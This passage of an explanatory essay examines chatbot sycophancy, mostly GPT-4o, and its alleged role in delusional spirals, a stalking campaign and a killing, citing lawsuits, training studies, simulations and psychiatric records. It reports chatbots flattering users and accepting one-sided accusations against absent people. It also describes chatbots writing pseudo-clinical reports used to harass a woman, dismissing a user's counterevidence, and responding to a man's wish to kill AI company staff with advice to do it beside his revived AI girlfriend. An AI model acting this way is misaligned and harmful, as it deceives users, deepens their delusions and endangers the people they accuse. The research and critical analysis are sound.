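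The explanation is plausible, particularly for conversations about other people. If a man gives a thumbs-up to a reply that calls his ex-girlfriend a narcissist, the company records a satisfied user, and she has no way to rate the reply. Besides flattery, OpenAI's own list of the update's effects includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. The model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval was part of what had gone wrong in training, so testing for it was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process included no specific test for it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results,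 and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update was fully live for only about three days, so it can't explain most of the cases. Soelberg's conversations turned to his mother in July, more than two months after the rollback, and Doe's ex-boyfriend reported his sanity score the same month. OpenAI had returned to an earlier version that it described as more balanced, but this was still GPT-4o, the model that Cheng and colleagues found siding with people whom Reddit users had blamed.

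OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last change may not help much with fixated users, because they may remain satisfied with the chatbot. After months of heavy use, Doe's ex-boyfriend praised ChatGPT for listening to him in a way no person had.

### Training for warmth

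Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly, and this can increase agreement even when nobody rates the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write in that style, then tested them on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

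The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions gave more wrong answers on all four tests, with the largest increase, 8.6 percentage points, on the medical questions. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
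| The question and an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The range of 10 to 30 points in the study's abstract must describe particular models or conditions, because the average for plain questions is lower. Sadness and a false belief each widened the gap, and a person writing about a breakup may express both.

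Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics. A company that ran only those standard tests would therefore miss the problem. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

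A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, also titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), uses the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from human conversation, in which kind people often avoid contradicting each other.

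These results don't transfer directly to advice about relationships, because the test questions had correct answers and the researchers say they have only early evidence of more agreement in personal advice. They also point out that companies may use more sophisticated training that avoids some of the loss. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone alone had no effect on how right people felt, but here training for warmth changed the answers as well as the tone.

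### Taking the description as a premise

Even if a company removed every reward for agreement, a chatbot would still have to answer on the basis of what the user tells it. If a man writes that his ex-girlfriend has gone silent to punish him, the most likely continuation accepts his explanation, because in most text what a narrator says about his own life stays true to the end. People usually want their accounts accepted. Someone who writes that his flight is cancelled and asks what to do next doesn't want to discuss whether it really is.

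Models can accept a false premise even when they have the information to correct it. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each one while naming the wrong poet. The assistants frequently went along with the mistake, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath. This behaviour became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, so rewards probably contributed to it, but some sycophancy was present before that stage. When a user describes someone who is absent, the model doesn't have the information to correct a false account.

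Doe's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), quotes the "Strict Mode" report about her, which counted it against her that the record contained "zero instances of admitting personal contribution to rupture". Her lawyers say ChatGPT had only what her ex-boyfriend supplied. If so, the missing admissions may show only which messages he chose. Even an impartial reader could treat their absence as evidence against her after forgetting who had put the record together.

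Acceptance of premises may also explain why *ELEPHANT* found that models often told both narrators of the same quarrel that they weren't at fault. A model that flattered its users would do this, but so would one that believed each story as written and judged it fairly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same account and varying who is asking. If the model sided with the narrator just as often when the person asking was a stranger to the narrator, a tendency to please the user couldn't be the main reason.

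Some evidence suggests that sycophancy has more than one origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 versions of openly available models, from the raw model to the finished release, and reported two kinds with different origins. One kind, dropping an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the raw models and present in every version with further training. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Doe's ex-boyfriend described something similar in his email about the sanity score.

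*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed types of sycophancy by examining a model's internal activity in 948 situations involving social pressure. From the model's fourteenth layer on, this activity separated the three types perfectly, while a program given only the text of the replies identified the type 57.8 per cent of the time. This is modest support for the idea that sycophancy has several causes, since the researchers defined the types in advance, and none of the types is the acceptance of a one-sided account.

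The remedy depends on the cause. Where training increases agreement with false beliefs, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the reward for such answers to stop the increase. They prove that this is the smallest correction that works in their idealised setting, but they haven't tried it in actual training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which they admit is difficult when the user conveys a view through selective framing. A more basic problem with accusations against absent people is that the developer would have to know which ones are false. Penalising agreement with every accusation would also penalise replies that agree with a woman who truthfully describes a violent husband.

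#### Did OpenAI tell the model not to object?

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that it made this problem worse by relaxing an instruction to challenge false premises. Doe's lawyers write that GPT-4o "treated every premise as one worth exploring". Parents whose son died after he got drug advice from ChatGPT cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, in their complaint. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, they allege that an updated Spec told the chatbot to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to try to change anyone's mind.

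An instruction like that could make a model less willing to dispute an accusation, but it doesn't require the model to accept one. A chatbot can avoid challenging a man's opinion of his ex-girlfriend and still say that it doesn't know why she went silent. To show that OpenAI relaxed an instruction, the plaintiffs also need an earlier instruction to challenge false premises, and the words quoted from the Spec don't include one.

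By the spring of 2025, the published Spec contained guidance against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had "an entire section" on the subject. He thought the April update clearly violated it. OpenAI agrees that the Spec discourages sycophancy. The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, which would cover people like Doe.

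But the Spec describes only how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and GPT-4o didn't always behave that way. The Spec can't prove that the company did nothing wrong, and the sentence about changing minds is weak evidence that it did. The claim that an instruction was relaxed remains an allegation, which internal training documents might confirm or refute.

### Do companies profit from sycophancy?

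Some plaintiffs say OpenAI wanted a sycophantic product. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns a woman's suicide, alleges that the company designed GPT-4o for sycophantic conversations "to keep the user hooked and engaged". Another suit, covered by Daily Journal, alleges that OpenAI put engagement before safety and instructed the model to "never change or quit the conversation". Tauler, a lawyer who commented on that suit, thought it borrowed its theory from litigation over social media addiction.

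Part of this argument is convincing. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot, and OpenAI released the April update partly because the users who tried it liked it. A company that chooses between versions of a model by what users like will tend to choose the more agreeable one, even if nobody there wants the model to flatter people.

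It is harder to show that long, sycophantic conversations make money. Doe's ex-boyfriend subscribed to ChatGPT Pro, which has a flat monthly fee, so each extra hour of use costs OpenAI money for computing and brings in nothing directly. The company would benefit if users became too attached to cancel, and he does seem to have been attached. After OpenAI reinstated his account in August 2025 without the Pro features, he begged its staff to call him and wrote that it was "a matter of life or death".

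Sycophancy also exposes a company to lawsuits and bad publicity. The October 2025 Spec lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, and Anthropic reports that it halved sycophancy in relationship guidance between two versions of Claude. These efforts show that companies sometimes act against sycophancy even though users like it, but not that the incentive for it is gone.

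OpenAI's account of what happened in April 2025 suggests carelessness more than a plan to hook people, but the company would naturally prefer that explanation. OpenAI also admits in it that it knew about the risk and released the model without specifically testing for it. Evidence of a deliberate choice would have to come from inside the company, such as a message in which someone noticed that sycophancy kept users coming back and argued for leaving it in.

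## How does a suspicion grow over a long series of conversations?

A man who keeps asking a chatbot about his ex-girlfriend may get hundreds of replies in a month, and each one becomes part of the text the chatbot uses to write the next. Suppose he wonders in passing whether she is trying to spoil his new job. The chatbot answers that the timing is striking and that some people can't bear to see a former partner succeed. The next evening he writes, "Since she's trying to cost me this job, should I warn my manager?" He now treats his guess, and the motive the chatbot supplied, as fact and asks what to do about it.

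By the second evening, the chatbot's context, which is the text it works from, contains the man's suspicion, the chatbot's reply taking it seriously, and a new message in which he treats it as settled. The chatbot would have to contradict both him and its own earlier reply to ask whether the manager is doing anything at all. It is more likely to give advice about her, perhaps with a reason to hurry, and he can bring that back as fact on the third evening.

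Starting a new conversation would clear this text, unless the product has a memory feature. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of sycophancy in systems with memory, describes how these systems work. One component extracts short snippets from a conversation, a second retrieves those that seem relevant to a later message, and a third inserts them into the context. A snippet here might read, "User's ex-girlfriend is trying to sabotage his new job." It would omit his doubts and the fact that the chatbot suggested the motive. If he opens a new conversation for a fresh opinion, the chatbot may start from the old conclusion.

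### Ten agreements

Suppose the man gives a probability of 10 per cent to the belief that she is plotting against him. He asks the chatbot, and it agrees with him. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, tells him how far to move:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. Say he assumes that the chatbot would agree 60 per cent of the time if she were plotting and 40 per cent if she weren't. The ratio is 1.5. His 10 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11, and each agreement multiplies those odds by 1.5.

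| Agreements so far | Odds that she is plotting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 27.3% |
| 6 | 1.27 | 55.9% |
| 10 | 6.41 | 86.5% |
| 17 | 109 | 99.1% |

After the chatbot has agreed with him six times, he thinks she is probably plotting, and after 17 times he is almost certain, although he has learned nothing new about her. His arithmetic is correct, but he mistakes the chatbot for an adviser whose agreement depends on what she is really doing. He also counts each agreement as separate evidence, even though the chatbot has heard the same story from him every time.

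If he knows that the chatbot always agrees, the probability of agreement is 100 per cent whether she is plotting or not. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so his suspicion stays at 10 per cent however often he asks.

Most real users would be somewhere in between. Suppose he knows that half the replies are automatic agreement and thinks the other half are honest. The probability of agreement is then 80 per cent if she is plotting and 70 per cent if she isn't, a ratio of about 1.14. Ten agreements in a row would still raise his suspicion from 10 to about 30 per cent. A small increase in suspicion would be justified if half the replies really were honest, but the chatbot knows only his side of the story, so none of its replies can give an informed opinion about hers.

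### A simulation with rational users

Chandra and colleagues built a fuller version of this for *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The simulation picks it at random according to her current belief, so a user who is 70 per cent sure of something states it 70 per cent of the time.
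2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, which gives the same likelihood ratio of 1.5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With a probability of π, it gives a sycophantic reply, which means that it chooses or invents whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
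4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, and counted how many users ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when every reply was. In that last case the replies carried no information about the world, and each user became certain of whichever opinion she had happened to state first. Many users therefore became certain of the truth, but with no better reason than those who became certain of the false claim.

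A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer of these users than a sycophantic one did at every value of π above zero, so invention alone doesn't explain the result. The sycophantic chatbot misled more users because it matched its replies to the user's current opinion, and those replies then influenced her next opinion.

Chandra and colleagues also tested users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and who estimated from its replies how often it was. Spirals were much rarer among these users, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, the rate fell because users noticed the frequent flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped users who trusted it, but selected truths misled wary users more than inventions did, probably because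 selection is harder to detect.

Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a great mathematical discovery. Both men began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept growing anyway, according to Chandra and colleagues, who cite press reports on the transcripts.

The paper's title slightly overstates what the simulation shows. A user who wrongly assumes that her adviser is impartial will obviously be misled, however well she reasons. The result for informed users is more surprising but smaller, and in some versions spirals were only slightly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The simulated users also have no friends, newspapers or other way to check a claim. Spirals were rarer when users started with more confidence in the truth, like the man who gives the plot only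 a 10 per cent chance, but the overall pattern was the same. The simulation shows that sycophancy could be enough to produce a spiral in a person who reasons well, but not how often this happens.

### Does a chatbot agree more with someone it knows?

In the simulation, the rate of sycophancy stays constant across rounds. With real chatbots, it may rise as they accumulate information about a user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 American students, who used the study's chatbot instead of their usual one for two weeks. Each student sent an average of 90 messages, about coursework, cooking, travel and other topics.

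The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on the forum Am I the Asshole in which users had blamed the writer. Each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no background, with a student's two weeks of conversation in the context, or with a short memory profile that a program had made from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

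| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with past conversations, in points | Change with a memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are in percentage points because they come from a linear regression. With a memory profile, the share of cases in which Gemini cleared the writer would have risen from under a third to about three quarters.

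Surprisingly, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations in three of the models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the facts in it. Two other results support this explanation. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, and some models became more agreeable even when the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about any user. A model that has to treat someone as familiar may become more accommodating for that reason alone.

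The same study also tested how models explain politics. Their explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when they could accurately infer those views from earlier conversations. If the same is true of quarrels, a chatbot that has learned how a man sees his ex-girlfriend could start describing events from his point of view without ever saying that he is right.

Neither test quite reproduces the loop. The students' conversations were mostly about ordinary things, and the researchers left out romantic conflicts. They also built the memory profiles with a simple method borrowed from earlier work, because companies don't expose their memory features to outside testing. A stored note that already contains the accusation could well have a larger effect. But GPT 5.1 didn't become significantly more agreeable with either kind of user background, so developers can apparently avoid this.

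### What the chat logs contain

The most detailed record of real delusional spirals is the set of chat logs from 19 people that Moore and colleagues analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and the longest conversation had 5,067 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

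There were too many messages to read closely, so the team drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as express a violent thought or dismiss counterevidence. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted every message, taking into account the three messages before it. In a check of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the human majority 78 per cent of the time.

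Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand or historic significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of theirs. The paper reports some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they include messages that only restate what the user wrote, as a good listener would.

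The logs contain very little about partners or parents. Nine of the 19 people discussed whether the AI was conscious, nine developed pseudoscientific theories, and three felt watched. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports by users and people close to them, found a similar mix. Nearly half of the 102 reports that involved delusions included a belief that the AI was conscious. The next most common themes were religion, mysticism and scientific discovery.

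One log more closely resembles the stalking cases. A user who had come to believe the chatbot was conscious showed it articles and accounts from people they knew suggesting it wasn't. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". Doe's lawyers allege roughly the same thing, except that the supposed discovery was a cure for sleep apnea.

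#### Replies to violent thoughts

Gemini flagged 133 messages in which users seemed to express violent thoughts about others, and two of the researchers confirmed 82 of them by hand. The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind these messages about 60 per cent of the time and discouraged violence only 17 per cent of the time. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged it or pointed to outside help 56 per cent of the time.

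The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence. The introduction and a chart give a third of cases, while the main text gives 17 per cent for encouraging or facilitating it. The lower figure may be a mistake, because it is nearly the same as the rate at which the chatbots discouraged violence. Either rate would be alarming, but the sample is only 82 messages from 19 people, and a few of them may have sent most of the messages.

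In one exchange, a man wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to burn the employees afterwards, do it with her beside him. This suggestion would delay the violence, but it treated the killing as real and as a reason for revenge.

Most of this evidence concerns models that companies have since replaced. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 589 conversation histories built from the logs of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals.

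### Who influences whom?

When a user and a chatbot both grow more extreme over a log, each may be driving the other, or the user may be getting worse and the chatbot only following. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities with a statistical model of logs from 19 people, apparently the same ones. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much a delusional message raised the odds of further ones and how quickly the effect faded.

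| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in messages by the party affected | Average strength across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, where 0.7 doubles the odds and 1.1 triples them. A delusional message from the user had a huge effect on the chatbot's next reply, but this almost disappeared within a few replies. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which fits the idea that a chatbot tends to stick to what it has already written.

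The model fitted the logs much less well when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is the best evidence so far that the user and the chatbot influence each other. The study was not an experiment, which would be unethical, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't measure could be affecting both parties. For instance, a user who is becoming manic might send more delusional messages for days, whatever the chatbot replies. The chatbot's apparent influence on its own later replies could also come partly from the subject of the conversation. If a conversation stays on telepathy for an hour, delusional replies will follow one another even if none of them causes the next.

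The labels are imperfect too. During validation, the majority of human raters disagreed with the automatic labeller on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

### Technological folie à deux

Folie à deux, or madness of two, is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to chatbots. In their account, the user contributes ordinary human habits, such as preferring information that confirms what he already thinks, while the chatbot contributes sycophancy and a capacity to adapt to whatever role the conversation suggests. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

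Isolation matters a great deal in this account. A lonely or socially anxious person may come to prefer talking to a chatbot because he doesn't risk rejection or have to attend to anyone else's needs. He then talks less with people who might tell him he is wrong. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy chatbot use was associated with loneliness and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use as much as it resulted from it.

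Such a person loses evidence that would lower the odds. In the earlier arithmetic, a friend who knows the ex-girlfriend and doubts the plot supplies a likelihood ratio below 1. If the man gave the friend's doubt the same weight as the chatbot's agreement, he would need to hear it ten times to get back from 86.5 to 10 per cent, and few friends would repeat it that often. If the chatbot tells him that the friend is naive or has been talking to the ex-girlfriend, the friend's disagreement counts as evidence for the plot, and every attempt to reassure him raises the odds. ChatGPT did something similar when it treated the anger of Soelberg's mother over the printer as a sign of her complicity.

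To illustrate their account, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result mainly shows that the model adapts to a paranoid partner. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative, but two of them work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

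#### Objections

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises the comparison with folie à deux. In the classic description, a person with psychosis passes his delusion to a healthy companion, whose belief is absurd but not insane. A chatbot has no psychosis to pass on, and some users may be more seriously ill than the companion in the classic cases. The comparison may therefore be "more figurative than accurate". The latest diagnostic manuals also no longer list folie à deux as a separate diagnosis, and in most of the chatbot cases nobody has established what illness, if any, the person has.

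The criticism of the name is fair, but it matters less for the mechanism, because Dohnány and colleagues write only that the result resembles a folie à deux and do not claim that a chatbot believes anything. The comparison also looks less strange if the roles are reversed, so that the man brings the suspicion and the chatbot takes it up as the healthy companion would. He then hears his own idea back from what seems to be a second person.

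A more serious objection is that the user's belief might have developed in the same way without the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues note that people built delusions around radio and television long before chatbots, and that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. A chatbot that had argued with the man every night might have lost his trust without changing his mind.

### When the suspicion becomes a document

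A chatbot can also turn a suspicion into a report with headings, clinical terms and a score. If the man asks for a psychological assessment of his ex-girlfriend, the chatbot has only the same messages as before, so the report contains no new evidence about her and should not change how likely he thinks his suspicion is. It may well make him more confident, because people associate this format with a professional who has examined someone. Dohnány and colleagues describe a user whose own interpretations come back to him with "a veneer of objective external validation". They mean chatbot conversations in general, but the phrase fits these reports especially well.

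Saving the report as a separate file also separates it from the chat, where he can scroll up and see that he supplied every incident in it and asked for a list of her narcissistic traits. If he pastes the report into a new conversation as background, the chatbot will have what looks like a clinical finding in its context, possibly with no sign that a chatbot wrote it.

He can also send the report to other people, as Doe's ex-boyfriend allegedly did with dozens of reports about her. A manager who receives a rambling email from an employee's former partner will probably dismiss it. She may hesitate to dismiss a report with twelve scored dimensions and formal citations, or at least pass it to human resources. If she replies that the company is looking into it, he can read that as confirmation and take it back to the chatbot. The woman he accused then has to answer a diagnosis that no clinician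 made, in front of people who have never seen the conversation it came from.

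## How much of the harm can be attributed to the chatbot?

Someone who says that ChatGPT caused a killing or a stalking campaign may mean that it started the perpetrator's belief about the victim, strengthened a belief he already held, directed his suspicion at that particular victim, or helped him carry out the act. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a case may support one and leave the others open.

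| Claim about the chatbot | Evidence it would need | Known case that comes closest | What is missing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| It started the belief | A record of what the person believed before the first relevant chat | Gates's wife, if ChatGPT invented her fears as he alleges | The replies that gave her new fears, and her own account |
| It strengthened the belief | Signs that conviction grew after the replies, and grounds for thinking it would have grown less without them | Soelberg | Any way of knowing how he would have fared without ChatGPT |
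| It directed the belief at a particular person | A dated log in which the chatbot is the first to connect that person with the threat | Soelberg, whose suspicion turned to his mother | The complete log and any stored notes about her |
| It helped carry out the act | The material it wrote, and the request for it | Doe's ex-boyfriend | The prompts |

The easiest claim to support is that the chatbot helped someone carry out the harm, because that help leaves documents behind. Doe has copies of the reports that her ex-boyfriend sent to her family and colleagues, and their purpose is clear whatever his mental state was. He could have harassed her without the chatbot, but he probably would not have had dozens of clinical-looking assessments to send.

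A chatbot can agree with a belief without strengthening it. Soelberg's videos show that ChatGPT agreed with him, but we can only infer that this made him more certain. The inference is reasonable because he cited the replies as confirmation, though someone as suspicious as he was might have found confirmation elsewhere.

It makes little sense to ask what percentage of a killing a chatbot caused. Suppose a paranoid man kills his mother after a chatbot keeps confirming his suspicions, and he wouldn't have killed her if either the paranoia or the chatbot's confirmation had been absent. Each then accounts for 100 per cent of the harm, and the shares add up to 200 per cent. Prior illness therefore doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, just as having asthma doesn't rule out smoke as a cause of an attack. It is more useful to ask whether the same person would have come to the same harm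 as soon without the chatbot. Courts ask a version of this question under their own rules.

### The case for a causal role

The best evidence of a chatbot's contribution is content that appeared in its replies before the user had mentioned it. ChatGPT examined Soelberg's restaurant receipt and claimed to find references to his mother in it, whereas a television broadcasts the same programme to everyone. *Characterizing the spiral* uses this reply and the one about the printer to illustrate a possible shift from delusions about a technology to delusions that a person builds together with it. The paper presents this shift as a working hypothesis.

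A medical case comes closer to showing that a chatbot started a belief about someone else. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. They had found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, the earliest from three months before. The bot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold and a slight fever, and she hadn't slept for a week. The lack of sleep could be a cause of psychosis or an early symptom of it.

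Timing alone is weaker evidence. To find out whether a drug causes a side effect, doctors may stop it and see whether the problem returns when the patient takes it again. *Characterizing the spiral* summarises a case report by Pierre and colleagues that partly fits this pattern. The patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotics, which alone could explain the relapse.

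Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by assigning people to chatbots at random. If eight exchanges can affect how right people feel in a quarrel, months of agreement would probably have some effect on someone who was already suspicious. But nobody has tested whether feeling right leads to stalking or violence.

For people with delusions, the closest thing to an experiment is a statistical study of 19 users' logs by Mehta and colleagues. They tested for Granger causality, which is weaker than actual causation. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if knowing its past improves predictions of the other, beyond what the other's own past allows. The chatbots' messages improved predictions of the users' later messages in this way. But a falling barometer also helps predict storms without causing them, so Mehta and colleagues treat the result as support for a causal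 role, not proof.

### The case against

People held delusions about their spouses and neighbours, stalked former partners and killed relatives long before chatbots existed. The National Institute of Justice published its overview of stalking in 2007, 15 years before ChatGPT. Technology has also featured in delusions for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A 1919 paper, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, described a patient's delusion of an "influencing machine" with invisible wires that led to her bed. A patient who might once have blamed such a machine may now talk about ChatGPT without being any more ill.

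This history shows that none of these harms requires a chatbot. Chatbots may still contribute to them, since they reply to the patient, which radio never did. To find out, we would need to know whether such harms have become more common, which we can't learn by counting chatbot cases.

Heavy use could also be a symptom, as it may have been for Whittemore. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident who founded a research group on AI and mental health at the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of a patient who showers often during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it.

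In at least one clinical case, the illness clearly came before the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. He began spending most of his evenings with a chatbot in the weeks after that. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have made recovery harder. If his family had noticed his chatbot use before his delusions, the same events might have looked like a case of AI psychosis.

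Several people in the known cases, including Soelberg and Dadig, already had histories of bipolar disorder, alcoholism or apparent harassment. This is strong evidence against the claim that a chatbot started their problems, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it made those problems worse or directed them at a particular person. For example, an unstable man may live with his mother for years and become dangerous to her only when something convinces him that she is part of a plot against him.

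Reporters and lawyers also chose these cases because the chatbot was prominent in them, so a stalker who used ChatGPT only for unrelated tasks wouldn't be included. The quoted messages are a selection too, which weakens the evidence, but we can't tell from this whether the complete logs would make the chatbot seem more or less responsible.

### What patient records show

Psychiatric records avoid some of this selection because clinicians wrote them for other purposes. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that 181 notes about 126 patients mentioned ChatGPT or chatbots. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients). Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed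 constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what staff had written down. He is probably right that it missed many cases. Relying on staff notes also makes the rise in such notes over time hard to interpret, and he attributes part of it to growing awareness among staff. The notes could not show whether the patients would have got worse without using a chatbot.

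In a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (JAMA Psychiatry, 7 October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read by hand the notes of patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent of the 215,712. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

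The team also judged what role the chatbot played in each of the 28 cases, using four categories from earlier work. A "catalyst" brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, while an "amplifier" worsens existing symptoms. A "coauthor" develops a harmful story with the user, and an "object" is what the delusion is about.

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier | 18 |
| Object | 6 |
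| Catalyst | 3 |
| Coauthor | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether chatbots start delusions or strengthen them, and it favours strengthening by six to one. But the team based its judgements on clinicians' notes, and the rating system has not been clinically validated. The team may have found no chatbot that coauthored a delusion only because busy clinicians seldom record who introduced which idea. Soelberg's chats look like coauthorship, but a two-line note about him might have read "believes mother is spying on him, uses ChatGPT".

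Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. A more mundane explanation is that harmless chatbot use, such as asking for recipes, is more likely to be recorded in the notes of patients who have attended the same clinic for years. A first psychotic episode also doesn't imply that someone was healthy before it, as 16 of the 28 had already been in a psychiatric hospital.

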